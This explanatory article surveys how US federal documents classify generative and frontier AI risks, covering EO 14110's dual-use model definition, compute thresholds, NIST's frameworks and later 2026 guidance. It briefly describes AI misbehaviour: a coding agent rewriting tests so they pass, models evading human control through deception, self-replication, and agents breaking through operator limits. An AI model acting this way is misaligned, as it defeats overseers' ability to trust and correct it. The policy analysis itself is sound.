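# How United States federal documents classify the risks of generative and frontier AI

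## What a federal AI risk category is and what it does

Since 2023, the White House, federal agencies and Congress have published several documents that classify the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Most deal with generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or computer code, or with frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Each document lists risks for its own purpose. The lists only partly overlap, and none is the single official list for the United States.

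A risk category in these documents is a label for a group of AI models, uses, harms or events, and the document attaches a duty, a test or some advice to that label. In April 2025, for example, the White House budget office labeled certain uses of AI by federal agencies "high-impact AI" and required agencies to take extra precautions with them. The label "covered frontier model", from June 2026, comes with a test. If a model does well enough on classified measures of hacking ability, its developer may give it to the government for review before release.

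An "SI control incident" is a case in which AI agents (systems that use software tools to act on their own) do something significant that nobody instructed and break through the limits their operator set. The category comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA. It brings only ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test such agents, from monitoring to notifying the government. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the name that President Trump ordered agencies to use for AI from 29 September 2026. The new name has not changed the legal meaning so far.

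How much a category matters depends on how well its rule identifies the dangerous cases and what happens to a model or use that falls within it. A precise definition changes little if no requirements follow from it. When the requirements are strict but the definition is vague, those affected have a reason to argue that the category doesn't cover them.

### Who writes the categories, and what force they have

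Six bodies come up again and again:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurement standards and technical guidance. It does not regulate AI companies. It also houses the government's AI testing center.
- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, prepares the federal budget and tells agencies how to run themselves.
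- The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has the job of protecting critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems, among much else.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), inside DHS, advises the operators of that infrastructure on digital and physical threats.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department, controls exports of sensitive goods, including advanced AI chips.
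- The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign electronic intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks.

The same wording can have very different legal force depending on the kind of document it appears in. Of the documents relevant here, a statute has the most force. It can bind companies and private citizens as well as agencies. Congress passes it and only Congress can repeal it, though a court can strike it down.

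An executive order is a President's written instruction. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, an order has legal force only if it rests on the President's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. The AI orders mostly instruct agencies, so they reach a company only where an agency has the legal power to act on the instruction.

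Executive orders are also easy to undo, because a later President can generally revoke them. Congress can cancel the legal effect of an order that rests on delegated power. The National Constitution Center's *Defining the president's constitutional powers to issue executive orders* explains that Congress cannot directly cancel an order that rests on powers belonging to the President alone. President Biden signed his main AI order, Executive Order 14110, in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it less than fifteen months later, in January 2025.

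An OMB memorandum gives agency heads instructions they must follow, but it places no direct duty on the public. It affects companies mostly when an agency writes the requirements into their contracts. OMB can replace a memorandum whenever the administration's policy changes, as long as the office still does what Congress requires by statute.

Agency guidance lacks the force of law, according to *Guidance Documents*, a bulletin from ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure. Agencies can bind the public through regulations, which they normally issue only after publishing a draft and taking comments. Guidance skips that process. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) reports critics' complaint that agencies nonetheless use guidance to bind companies without proper accountability.

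That complaint fits a regulator better than it fits NIST, which has no AI rules to enforce. But other bodies can give advisory categories practical force. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework, with illustrative risk tiers, for judging how banks use AI. The tiers are not law either, but banks will still care about them because their examiners have the framework.

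NIST guidance stays in place unless NIST revises or withdraws it, which a President can direct it to do. A document with little legal force can therefore outlast one with more. According to NIST's *Generative AI* page, Executive Order 14110 directed the agency to write a generative AI companion to its existing risk framework. NIST published the companion in July 2024. The order was revoked six months later, but the companion remained available for voluntary use.

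A report from Congress has no legal force. It can recommend a law, and its categories sometimes appear in later bills. The next Congress can ignore the report without revoking it.

### Four sources of harm

People who study AI safety often sort risks by where the harm starts. Four sources of harm cover most cases, and they provide a fixed basis for comparing federal schemes that sort risks by quite different rules.

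Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of an AI system. For example, someone with no chemistry training might get a chatbot to walk him through making a nerve agent.

The accident category covers harm that nobody intended, caused by a system that fails or that people built or deployed badly. For example, a hospital's software might miss signs of infection in patients who differ from those in its training data.

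Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. For example, a company tells a coding agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests instead of fixing the program. The agent may well have had the ability to do its job, unlike the hospital software.

Structural risk is harm that comes from how AI changes markets, institutions or rivalry between countries, rather than from a single misuse or failure. Suppose thousands of employers stop hiring beginners because AI now does their work. Some years later the occupation runs short of experienced people, though no employer did anything unusual.

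Real cases can seem to fit more than one category. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an AI agent obeys them, the agent looks misaligned to its owner, but this is misuse because the harm started with a person. Similarly, NIST, NSA and CISA call an action "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it.

Executive Order 14110 had language for all four sources, though it did not present them as a set. It covered harm to patients from "mistakes by or misuse of AI", models that evade human control through deception, dominant firms' use of chips and computing power against competitors, and harmful disruption of the labor force. Recent federal work on incidents covers less. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) separates cyberattacks on AI systems from harms that arise from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines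 AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may write a separate part of its incident guidance for each group. Neither group includes structural risk, which is reasonable because a slow change in the labor market is not an incident that anyone can respond to quickly.

### What counts as AI in federal law

Classifying AI risks requires a definition of AI. Congress provided one in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and the definition is now codified at 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3). It describes AI as a machine-based system that serves "human-defined objectives" by predicting, recommending or deciding things that affect real or virtual environments. Such a system uses inputs from machines and people to perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into a model through automated analysis, and use the model to work out options for information or action.

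This definition is very broad. It covers both a bank's credit-scoring program and the most capable frontier model, so it does not sort systems by risk. Later documents make those distinctions among the systems it covers. President Biden adopted it in Executive Order 14110, and the "super intelligence" order of 2026 also relies on it. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that only Congress can change it.

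The phrase "human-defined objectives" fits misalignment poorly, since the problem there is a goal that no human defined. A misaligned system would still count as AI, because people did give it objectives, but the definition has no term for goals that a system acquires in other ways. NIST's own framework uses a slightly different definition, adapted from international texts, that refers to "a given set of objectives" without specifying who set them.

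### The AI Risk Management Framework

The 2020 Act also directed NIST to write guidance on managing AI risk. In response, NIST published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023, after 18 months of work with more than 240 organizations, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The framework is voluntary and applies to any sector and any use of AI. Much of the later federal vocabulary comes from it.

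NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. It divides risk management into four functions, which a hospital, for example, could apply when considering software that flags patients with possible infections.

Under Govern, the hospital decides who is responsible for the software, how much risk it will tolerate and how it would retire the system. Under Map, it writes down what the software is for, who will use it, the limits of its knowledge and whom it could hurt. The hospital should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. Under Measure, it tests the software before use and regularly afterwards, and records any risks that it cannot measure. Under Manage, it ranks the risks, chooses whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one, and keeps a way to switch the system off if its results depart from the intended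 use. Users can pick the parts that suit them, as NIST does not present the functions as a checklist. After Govern, most would start with Map.

What the hospital measures is mostly a set of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

Validity and reliability are the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, since a system that gives wrong answers is not trustworthy just because it is private or well documented. The characteristics can conflict; for example, techniques that protect patients' privacy can make a model less accurate when data are sparse. NIST asks organizations to make such trade-offs openly but does not prescribe how to resolve them.

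The Framework also groups harms by who or what they affect. Harm to people covers damage to individuals' rights, safety or economic opportunity, discrimination against groups, and damage to society such as lost democratic participation. Harm to organizations covers disrupted operations, security breaches, financial loss and damaged reputation. Harm to ecosystems covers damage to connected systems, such as global finance and supply chains, and to the natural environment.

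Of the four sources of risk, this scheme handles accidents best. Most of its seven characteristics describe a system that works properly, and it covers misuse under security. For misalignment, NIST mainly offers the ability to shut down a system or intervene when it departs from its intended function. The scheme includes some structural harms under ecosystems, but its method is for one organization managing its own systems, and no single hospital or AI developer can manage harm to the global financial system.

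NIST's Framework advises that when an AI system poses unacceptable risk, including when "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until people can manage the risks sufficiently. This advice applies even if no harm has occurred yet.

Nothing in the Framework puts the advice into effect. NIST does not define "catastrophic", give a test for it or name an outside judge. It also sets no level of tolerable risk, because it regards that as a matter for each organization and context. A developer that judges its own risks tolerable can therefore continue and still claim to follow the Framework. NIST's restraint is defensible, since no single threshold could suit both a hiring tool and a frontier model. But NIST concedes that a framework like this may not yet be readily applicable where nobody has settled what risk is tolerable, and frontier models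 seem to be such a case.

While NIST was still drafting the Framework, a group at the University of California, Berkeley was working on this gap. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) makes recommendations specifically for events with very high or catastrophic consequences for society. NIST is now revising the Framework, as instructed in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

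### The main documents

Apart from the statutory definition, every entry in this table is an order, a memorandum, guidance or a report. No statute in the table sorts AI by how dangerous it is.

| Document | Date | What it sorts | Does it bind? | In force on 4 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI, U.S. Code, title 15, section 9401(3) | January 2021 | AI from other technology | Yes, wherever a law or order relies on it | Yes |
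| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | January 2023 | Harms by who suffers them; systems by trustworthiness | No | Available; NIST is revising it |
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Models by dangerous capability | Bound agencies | No; President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 |
| DHS safety and security guidelines for critical infrastructure | April 2024 | Threats to infrastructure by how AI is involved | No | Advice only; the order behind it is gone |
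| Bipartisan Senate AI working group's policy roadmap | May 2024 | Topics for legislation | No | Never had legal force |
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | July 2024 | Twelve risks of generative AI | No | Available |
| Bipartisan House AI task force report | December 2024 | Policy areas | No | Never had legal force |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | April 2025 | Federal agencies' own uses of AI | Yes, for agencies | Yes |
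| Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 | Models by hacking ability | Agencies yes; developers volunteer | Yes |
| NIST, NSA and CISA's Key Practices | October 2026 | Incidents in training and testing AI agents | No | Available |

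## How Executive Order 14110 defined a dangerous model

NIST's Framework advised developers to stop when risks became catastrophic, but left them to decide when that was. Nine months later, in *Executive Order 14110* (2023), President Biden tried to define which models the government itself should watch. Section 3(k) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a general-purpose model able to do serious damage. Under section 4.2, the Commerce Department had to require companies to report on such models. For that purpose the order used a much cruder test, the amount of computation used in training.

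Much of the trouble with the scheme arises because the definition and the computing test do not cover the same models.

### The five conditions in section 3(k)

A model belonged to the class only if it met all of these conditions:

- It learned from broad data.
- It generally used self-supervision. A self-supervised model learns by predicting missing parts of its data, such as the next word in a sentence, so people don't have to label the examples.
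- It had at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
- It worked across a wide range of contexts.
- It performed at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety, or somebody could easily modify it to do so.

The conditions on data, training method, size and range fit nearly every large chatbot and exclude software such as hospital programs that flag infections. The size condition, "tens of billions" of parameters, has no exact lower limit, and a model's size does not determine its ability. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model would stay outside the class no matter how much of the large model's ability it kept.

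Whether a model met the definition therefore depended mostly on the condition about dangerous performance, which was also the least exact. The order provided no measure of "high" performance or "serious" risk. It also did not assign any official to decide whether a particular model qualified, so in practice developers would have had to judge their own models.

The words about modification extend the definition to models that are not dangerous as released but could easily be made so. One way to modify a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. A model that answers questions about growing viruses poorly might answer them well after fine-tuning on laboratory protocols. If that change is easy, the model already counts as dangerous under section 3(k). The order also does not specify how cheap or quick a change must be to count as easy.

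### The three example capabilities

Section 3(k) introduces its three examples of dangerous performance with "such as by", so a model could qualify on other grounds. For example, the definition doesn't exclude a model that could manipulate markets well enough to bring down banks, which would threaten national economic security. Leaving the list open made sense because nobody in 2023 could have listed every dangerous capability in advance. But a developer whose model had none of the three capabilities couldn't be sure that the model was outside the class.

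In one of the order's examples, a model qualifies if it makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons much easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use. Help with any one of those steps is enough. A tester therefore has to compare what a non-expert can do with the model to what they could already do with textbooks and a search engine. Help for trained weapons scientists does not fit this example, though it might still fit the definition's general wording.

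The cyber example covers models that enable powerful attacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws against a wide range of targets. It includes no comparison with non-experts. The capability is dual-use because defenders also need to find flaws. In section 4.3 of the order, the Biden administration told the Defense and Homeland Security departments to run pilot projects using AI, such as large language models, to find and fix flaws in government software.

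The last of the three examples is a model "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". It is the only one that clearly covers misalignment, though "permitting" leaves it unclear whether the model does the evading or a person does it with the model's help, for instance to hide fraud from auditors. The example is also narrower than loss of control in general, because it requires deception or obfuscation. It leaves out systems that people cannot stop because they act too fast or because people have come to depend on them.

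### Why safeguards did not exempt a model

Under the last sentence of Section 3(k), a model stays in the class even if its developer gives users a version with technical safeguards against the dangerous capabilities. Training a chatbot to refuse questions about nerve agents, for example, would not remove it from the class.

A regulator who wants to know what would happen if a model's safeguards failed has to assess the model without them. Users sometimes prompt their way past a model's refusals, and anyone who steals its weights (its parameters, stored as a file) can fine-tune the refusals away. Safeguards can also change from week to week while the model's underlying ability stays the same.

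The label "dual-use foundation model" is a poor guide to a model's present danger. It covers both a closely guarded model that customers can use only through the developer's servers and an identical model that anyone can download, although the downloadable one is much easier to abuse. The order addressed that difference separately by commissioning a report on open weights.

### The reporting duty and the 10^26 threshold

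Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Companies had to describe their training plans and how they protected training from sophisticated threats. They also had to report who held the model weights, how the weights were guarded, and how the models performed in red-team tests, in which people deliberately attack or provoke a system to find its flaws.

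A definition based on capabilities is of little help with a model that doesn't exist yet, so the order used the amount of computation in training to determine which companies had to report. These thresholds were interim, to last until the Commerce Department wrote better ones. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are individual calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

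Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them if a cluster was in a single data center, had fast enough internal connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations. Real training runs get much less than the theoretical maximum out of their chips, so several weeks is more realistic.

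A common rule of thumb gives the training compute of a language model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens of training text

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, each parameter in use takes roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when training corrects the error. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

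For models whose developers disclose less, the research group Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Among biological models, EvolutionaryScale reported about 1.07 × 10^24 operations for ESM3, its 2024 protein model.

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Threshold that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^26 | Below, at about one-thirtieth |
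| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 10^26 | Below, at about one-fifth |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 10^26 | Above, about five times over |
| ESM3 (2024) | 1.07 × 10^24 | 10^23 | Above, about eleven times over |

xAI released Grok 4 after the order had been revoked, so it never had to report on the model under section 4.2. The training compute estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 could be far off, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of five to move either model across the reporting threshold.

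ESM3 is the clearest example of the gap between the two tests. It easily exceeded the reporting threshold but probably did not meet the definition in section 3(k), because it was trained on protein data, which is hardly "broad", and is a tool for biologists rather than for a wide range of contexts. The drafters evidently thought biological models could be dangerous with far less computation than other models, but they wrote the definition around general-purpose chatbots.

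### Two lists that do not match

NIST was supposed to write guidance on red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-team tests they had run for certain hazards. The order's list of these hazards differs from the examples in section 3(k).

| Hazard | Example in section 3(k)? | On the section 4.2 red-team list? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes, for non-experts | Yes, for non-state actors |
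| Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes, for non-experts | No |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Yes, if powerful, automated and wide-ranging | Yes, without those limits |
| Evading human control by deception | Yes | No |
| Using software or tools to influence real or virtual events | No | Yes |
| Self-replication or propagation | No | Yes |

Self-replication here means that a model copies itself to other computers and keeps running there. This ability is separate from deception, since a model that lies to its testers may have no way of copying itself. A developer that had tested for deception could therefore argue that the interim list did not require it to report the results, even though the definition treated deception as a mark of a dangerous model.

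The red-team list also includes earlier warning signs, such as the ability to use software tools to influence events. An AI agent does this when it books a flight, so the ability is not dangerous in itself, but an agent needs such skills before it can carry out a cyberattack or escape control unaided. It seems sensible to track those abilities before a model reaches the "high levels of performance" in section 3(k).

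The bigger weakness is that the interim duty covered only tests that a company "has conducted". A developer that had never tested for self-replication had no such result to report. The duty could even have slightly discouraged testing, since a company would have had to tell the government about any problems it found.

### The Defense Production Act and the proposed rule

The Biden administration relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make private companies report to the government. The Act lets the President make sure that American industry can supply the national defense. It gives the President the power to demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony, partly to study what the industrial base can produce. The President had delegated that power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its export-control bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

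BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It would have worked like this:

1. Every quarter, a company would notify BIS by email if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to within six months.
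2. BIS would send questions covering the subjects in section 4.2, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If BIS found the answers incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them. It would have seven days to answer follow-up questions.
4. A company with nothing new to report would confirm that each quarter, and could stop after seven quarters.

The trigger in step 1 covered "any AI model training run" of that size, whether or not the model met section 3(k), so a company that used 10^26 operations to train a weather model would also have had to notify BIS. BIS copied the section 3(k) definition into the draft but used it only to set the subject of the follow-up questions. A separate survey was to cover biological models.

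BIS also raised the connection speed for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines share one data center. It specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Counting the pair as one would cut a model's total roughly in half and could bring it under the threshold.

In the draft, BIS defined training to include fine-tuning but did not plainly say whether a company must add together the operations from separate stages. If a developer used 6 × 10^25 operations on initial training and the same number on later reinforcement learning (training by reward), the total of 1.2 × 10^26 would exceed the threshold, though neither stage would alone.

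The reporting category was nearly empty when BIS proposed the rule. According to the Federal Register notice, between zero and 15 companies, all of them well-resourced technology firms, exceeded the model or cluster thresholds in 2024, and the model threshold was above "all or virtually all" models in use. BIS expected the rule to take new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, a small burden for companies of this size.

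Because its proposed reporting rule relied on the Defense Production Act, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the rule in terms of national defense. It said the government needed to know whether models were reliable enough for military products, how well companies protected them, and whether adversaries might use them to develop weapons. This reasoning covers accidents and misuse fairly well, but self-replication less well. For self-replication, BIS argued that test results would show whether the defense industrial base needed more investment. The Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security and help for critical infrastructure, so the argument had some legal basis. Still, a law about industrial supply is an odd place to address whether a model can escape human control.

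BIS took comments until 11 October 2024 and never finalized the rule. The order's rescission in January 2025 removed the instruction behind the rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. The public cannot tell how useful the 2024 survey was, because the law keeps the answers confidential.

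### How NTIA applied the definition to open models

Section 4.6 of the order dealt with models whose weights anyone can download. It assigned the study of these models to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. The NTIA's July 2024 report recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being, but collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

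NTIA's report took its scope from section 3(k), with some adjustments. Its *Glossary* treats "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms, while acknowledging that not all foundation models have dual-use capabilities and that researchers apply the shorter term to models of any size. This made the report easier to read but blurred the distinction in section 3(k). A reader could take the conclusions to be about open models generally, although the order's request concerned dangerous ones.

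NTIA called the control-evasion example an "as-yet speculative risk". It reasoned that harm from loss of control would probably require more capable systems with wider permissions than AI had in 2024. It saw a special problem with open models, since anyone can remove their safeguards, adapt them and give them permissions the developer never intended. But it concluded that it could not yet discuss these risks in any depth. That was a reasonable view of the AI agents of 2024, though by October 2026 three federal agencies were publishing guidance on agents that break through their operators' limits.

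### Is computing power a good proxy for danger?

Critics of compute thresholds object that the government cares about what a model can do, while the number of operations measures only the computation used to train it. Sara Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds are likely to miss the risks they are meant to catch.

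This complaint gained force on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump rescinded the order, when DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek had built R1 by further training its V3 model, which had used about a thirtieth of the threshold amount of computation. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models, in mathematics and coding. These results show that strong general ability can arrive well below 10^26 operations, though they don't show that a model can help build a weapon.

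Even within one company, a model trained with more compute is not always more capable. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an older and generally weaker model. One reason is that developers were getting more out of reinforcement learning after the initial training. Models can also perform better by using more computation on each answer, which training thresholds do not count. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that growth in this kind of computation could derail governance built on training thresholds.

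The threshold can also catch too many models. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 45 and 148 models would pass 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. Many would be well behind the frontier by then. The order required Commerce to update its thresholds regularly, so this is more a problem with keeping the number fixed than with the original scheme.

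Despite these objections, a compute threshold can be applied before training starts, because developers have to budget chips and time in advance and so know roughly how much compute they will use. Weapons tests can only be run on a model that exists, so BIS's plan to hear about training runs six months ahead would have been impossible with a capability test alone. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) defend compute on these grounds as an initial filter that identifies models for closer scrutiny, but they argue that it should not by itself determine which safeguards a developer must adopt.

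President Trump's 2026 order on covered frontier models instead sorts models by classified cyber benchmarks. Benchmarks measure the ability that matters, but they require a working model. Federal guidance from October 2026 on agents in training and testing points to a hazard that can arise before release. A pre-release review could come too late to address that hazard, but with advance notice of a large training run, the government would at least know where to look.

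I think whether the compute threshold is justified depends on what it triggers. If a company that passes 10^26 operations has to answer some questions, a wrong classification does little harm, and compute is a decent way to choose whom to ask. The threshold is much harder to defend when it directly triggers a heavier consequence. Section 4.2(c) of the order came close to this by directing Commerce to propose rules making American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Until Commerce set criteria, a model counted as having that potential based only on its training compute and the size of the cluster, with no requirement to show that it could hack anything.

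The compute threshold also misses dangerous models that use little compute, so the order needed another way to find them. The order lowered the threshold for biological models but had no similar provision for efficient general-purpose models like R1.

### What outlived the order

The 10^26 threshold outlasted the order in federal regulation. In January 2025, days before the order was rescinded, BIS published its AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model weights. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the weight control used a compute threshold as a proxy for capability, as the order had. The threshold was again 10^26, and the rule exempted open-weight models. A company above the threshold would have needed an export license, a much heavier requirement than the order's questionnaire.

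Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it. A year later, Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule effective 19 November 2026, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that this also ended the control on model weights.

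The threshold is still used outside the federal government. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, whereas BIS had left unclear whether to add up the stages. A model can meet California's definition without showing any dangerous capability.

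## The twelve risks in NIST's Generative AI Profile

Executive Order 14110's reporting duty affected only a few companies, but section 4.1 of the order led to guidance on generative AI that any organization can use. NIST published the final text on 26 July 2024 as a companion to its 2023 *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. Both documents have the same main title, so people usually call the 2024 one the Generative AI Profile, after its subtitle. In NIST's terms, a profile adapts the Framework to one technology or setting.

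The Profile, which is voluntary, describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and suggests more than 200 actions for dealing with them.

### How NIST made the list

NIST drew on a public working group to develop the profile. The group concentrated on governance, testing before release, incident disclosure, and content provenance, which means keeping records of where a text or image came from and who has changed it. In April 2024 NIST published a draft of the profile, credited the group with identifying the twelve risks, and took comments until 2 June.

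The working group's four topics strongly influenced the suggested actions. NIST labels each action with the risks it addresses, and one action can carry several labels. By those labels, about 70 actions concern information integrity (false and misleading content), about 30 concern CBRN weapons and four concern the environment. These counts don't show which risks NIST considers most serious, as it does not rank them. Information integrity has so many actions because the working group had a lot to discuss about provenance.

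The draft Profile used "generative AI" to mean mostly dual-use foundation models, the class defined in section 3(k) of the order. The final text uses it to mean generative foundation models in general. Both versions quote the order's definition but omit its condition about dangerous performance. The Profile therefore applies to a shop's customer-service chatbot as well as to a model that could help someone make a weapon.

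### The twelve categories

The third column below sorts the categories by the four sources of harm: misuse, accident, misalignment and structural risk. The last column gives a grouping that NIST offers in a footnote as one possibility.

| Risk | Meaning in plain words | Main source of harm | NIST's optional grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to information or design help for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Misuse | Misuse |
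| Confabulation | False content that a model presents confidently | Accident | Technical |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, hate speech, or advice to commit crimes or self-harm | Misuse and accident | Technical |
| Data privacy | Leaks or unauthorized use of personal data, or working out who an anonymous person is | Accident, some misuse | All three groups |
| Environmental impacts | Damage from the heavy use of computing power | Structural | Societal |
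| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too alike | Accident, partly structural | Technical |
| Human-AI configuration | People trusting AI too much or too little, treating it as human, or becoming emotionally attached to it | Accident | Misuse |
| Information integrity | Easier production and spread of false or unreliable content | Misuse, some accident | Misuse |
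| Information security | Easier hacking with AI, and new ways to attack AI systems | Misuse | Misuse |
| Intellectual property | Unauthorized copying of protected work, or exposure of trade secrets | Accident, some misuse | Societal |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, and intimate images of adults made without consent | Misuse | Misuse |
| Value chain and component integration | Data, models or software from suppliers that nobody has properly checked or can trace | Accident | Technical |

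None of the twelve is mainly about misalignment. The draft did include it, under human-AI configuration.

The two classifications differ most on human-AI configuration. NIST's footnote puts this category under misuse, although a nurse who trusts a wrong summary has not misused anything. The footnote also uses the draft's names for two other categories. It looks as if NIST wrote the grouping for the draft, in which human-AI configuration covered abuse and misuse, and did not fully update it.

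### How the risks vary

NIST describes four dimensions along which the risks differ:

- The stage at which a risk arises, from design and development through to the system's retirement. Bad training data does its damage early, while a chatbot's users may only become dependent on it after months of use.
- The scope of the risk. It may lie in a single model, in one particular use of it, or in the wider "ecosystem", beyond any one organization.
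- The source. NIST mentions the model's design and training, its inputs and outputs, human behavior, and the way people and systems interact.
- The time scale. A faked intimate image can hurt someone immediately, whereas disinformation may wear down trust in public institutions over many years.

NIST leaves each organization to place the twelve categories along these dimensions, because the placement depends on the model and how people use it. This is sensible for an organization with a specific product in mind, but it means the dimensions don't determine what anyone should do.

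The list of twelve covers few structural risks. Under the dimension of scope, NIST's examples of ecosystem risk are effects on labor markets, creative work and access to opportunity, and "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organizations rely on the same model and so fail in the same way at the same time. Of these, only monocultures clearly fall under one of the twelve risks, homogenization. NIST acknowledges that ecosystem effects are hard to estimate precisely with current methods.

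### From a category to an action

NIST organizes its actions by the Framework's subcategories and gives each action a code. For instance, GV-1.3-003 is the third action under item 1.3 of the Govern function. That item covers how much risk management an organization needs, given the risk it is willing to accept. The other prefixes, MP, MS and MG, stand for Map, Measure and Manage. An organization worried about a certain risk category can look through the tables for that category's label.

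The draft's "CBRN information" category covered easier access to "materially nefarious" information about chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear weapons. NIST never explained how to distinguish such information from ordinary chemistry. The final text added "design capabilities", which extends the category to specialized tools that help scientists design molecules. These tools had fit poorly under Executive Order 14110's definition.

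Three of the actions with the CBRN label would affect a developer at different points:

1. Before it develops a "highly capable" model, the developer should write a plan for testing the model's CBRN and hacking abilities periodically, and a policy for responding to the results (GV-1.3-003).
2. It should check that the system properly handles requests for help with illegal or malicious activity, including building weapons and carrying out cyberattacks (MS-2.6-006).
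3. It should have a plan to halt development or deployment if a system poses an unacceptable risk (GV-1.3-007).

NIST made the final version stronger on weapons and hacking by adding the test plan and the plan to halt, neither of which was in the draft's table for Govern 1.3. It weakened the guidance on training data. In the draft, NIST recommended policies to keep CBRN information out of the data altogether, while in the final version it recommends "reasonable measures" to review the data and remove such information "where appropriate" (MG-3.1-004). One argument for the softer wording is that a model trained without any toxicology data would be of little use to a poison control center.

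A developer that took all three actions would have tests, some way of handling dangerous requests, and a way to stop. As under the Framework, it would still have to decide what counts as a bad result. NIST recommends minimum thresholds for "go/no-go" deployment decisions but does not specify any.

The Profile also differs from the Framework on halting. The Framework advises stopping when, for example, catastrophic risks are present. The Profile advises devising a plan for halting if risks are unacceptable, such as when "large-scale risks could occur". That condition is easier to meet, and having a plan ready in advance is useful, but NIST does not say to carry it out. The Framework's advice still applies, because NIST intended the Profile to add to it.

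### The evidence on weapons, then and now

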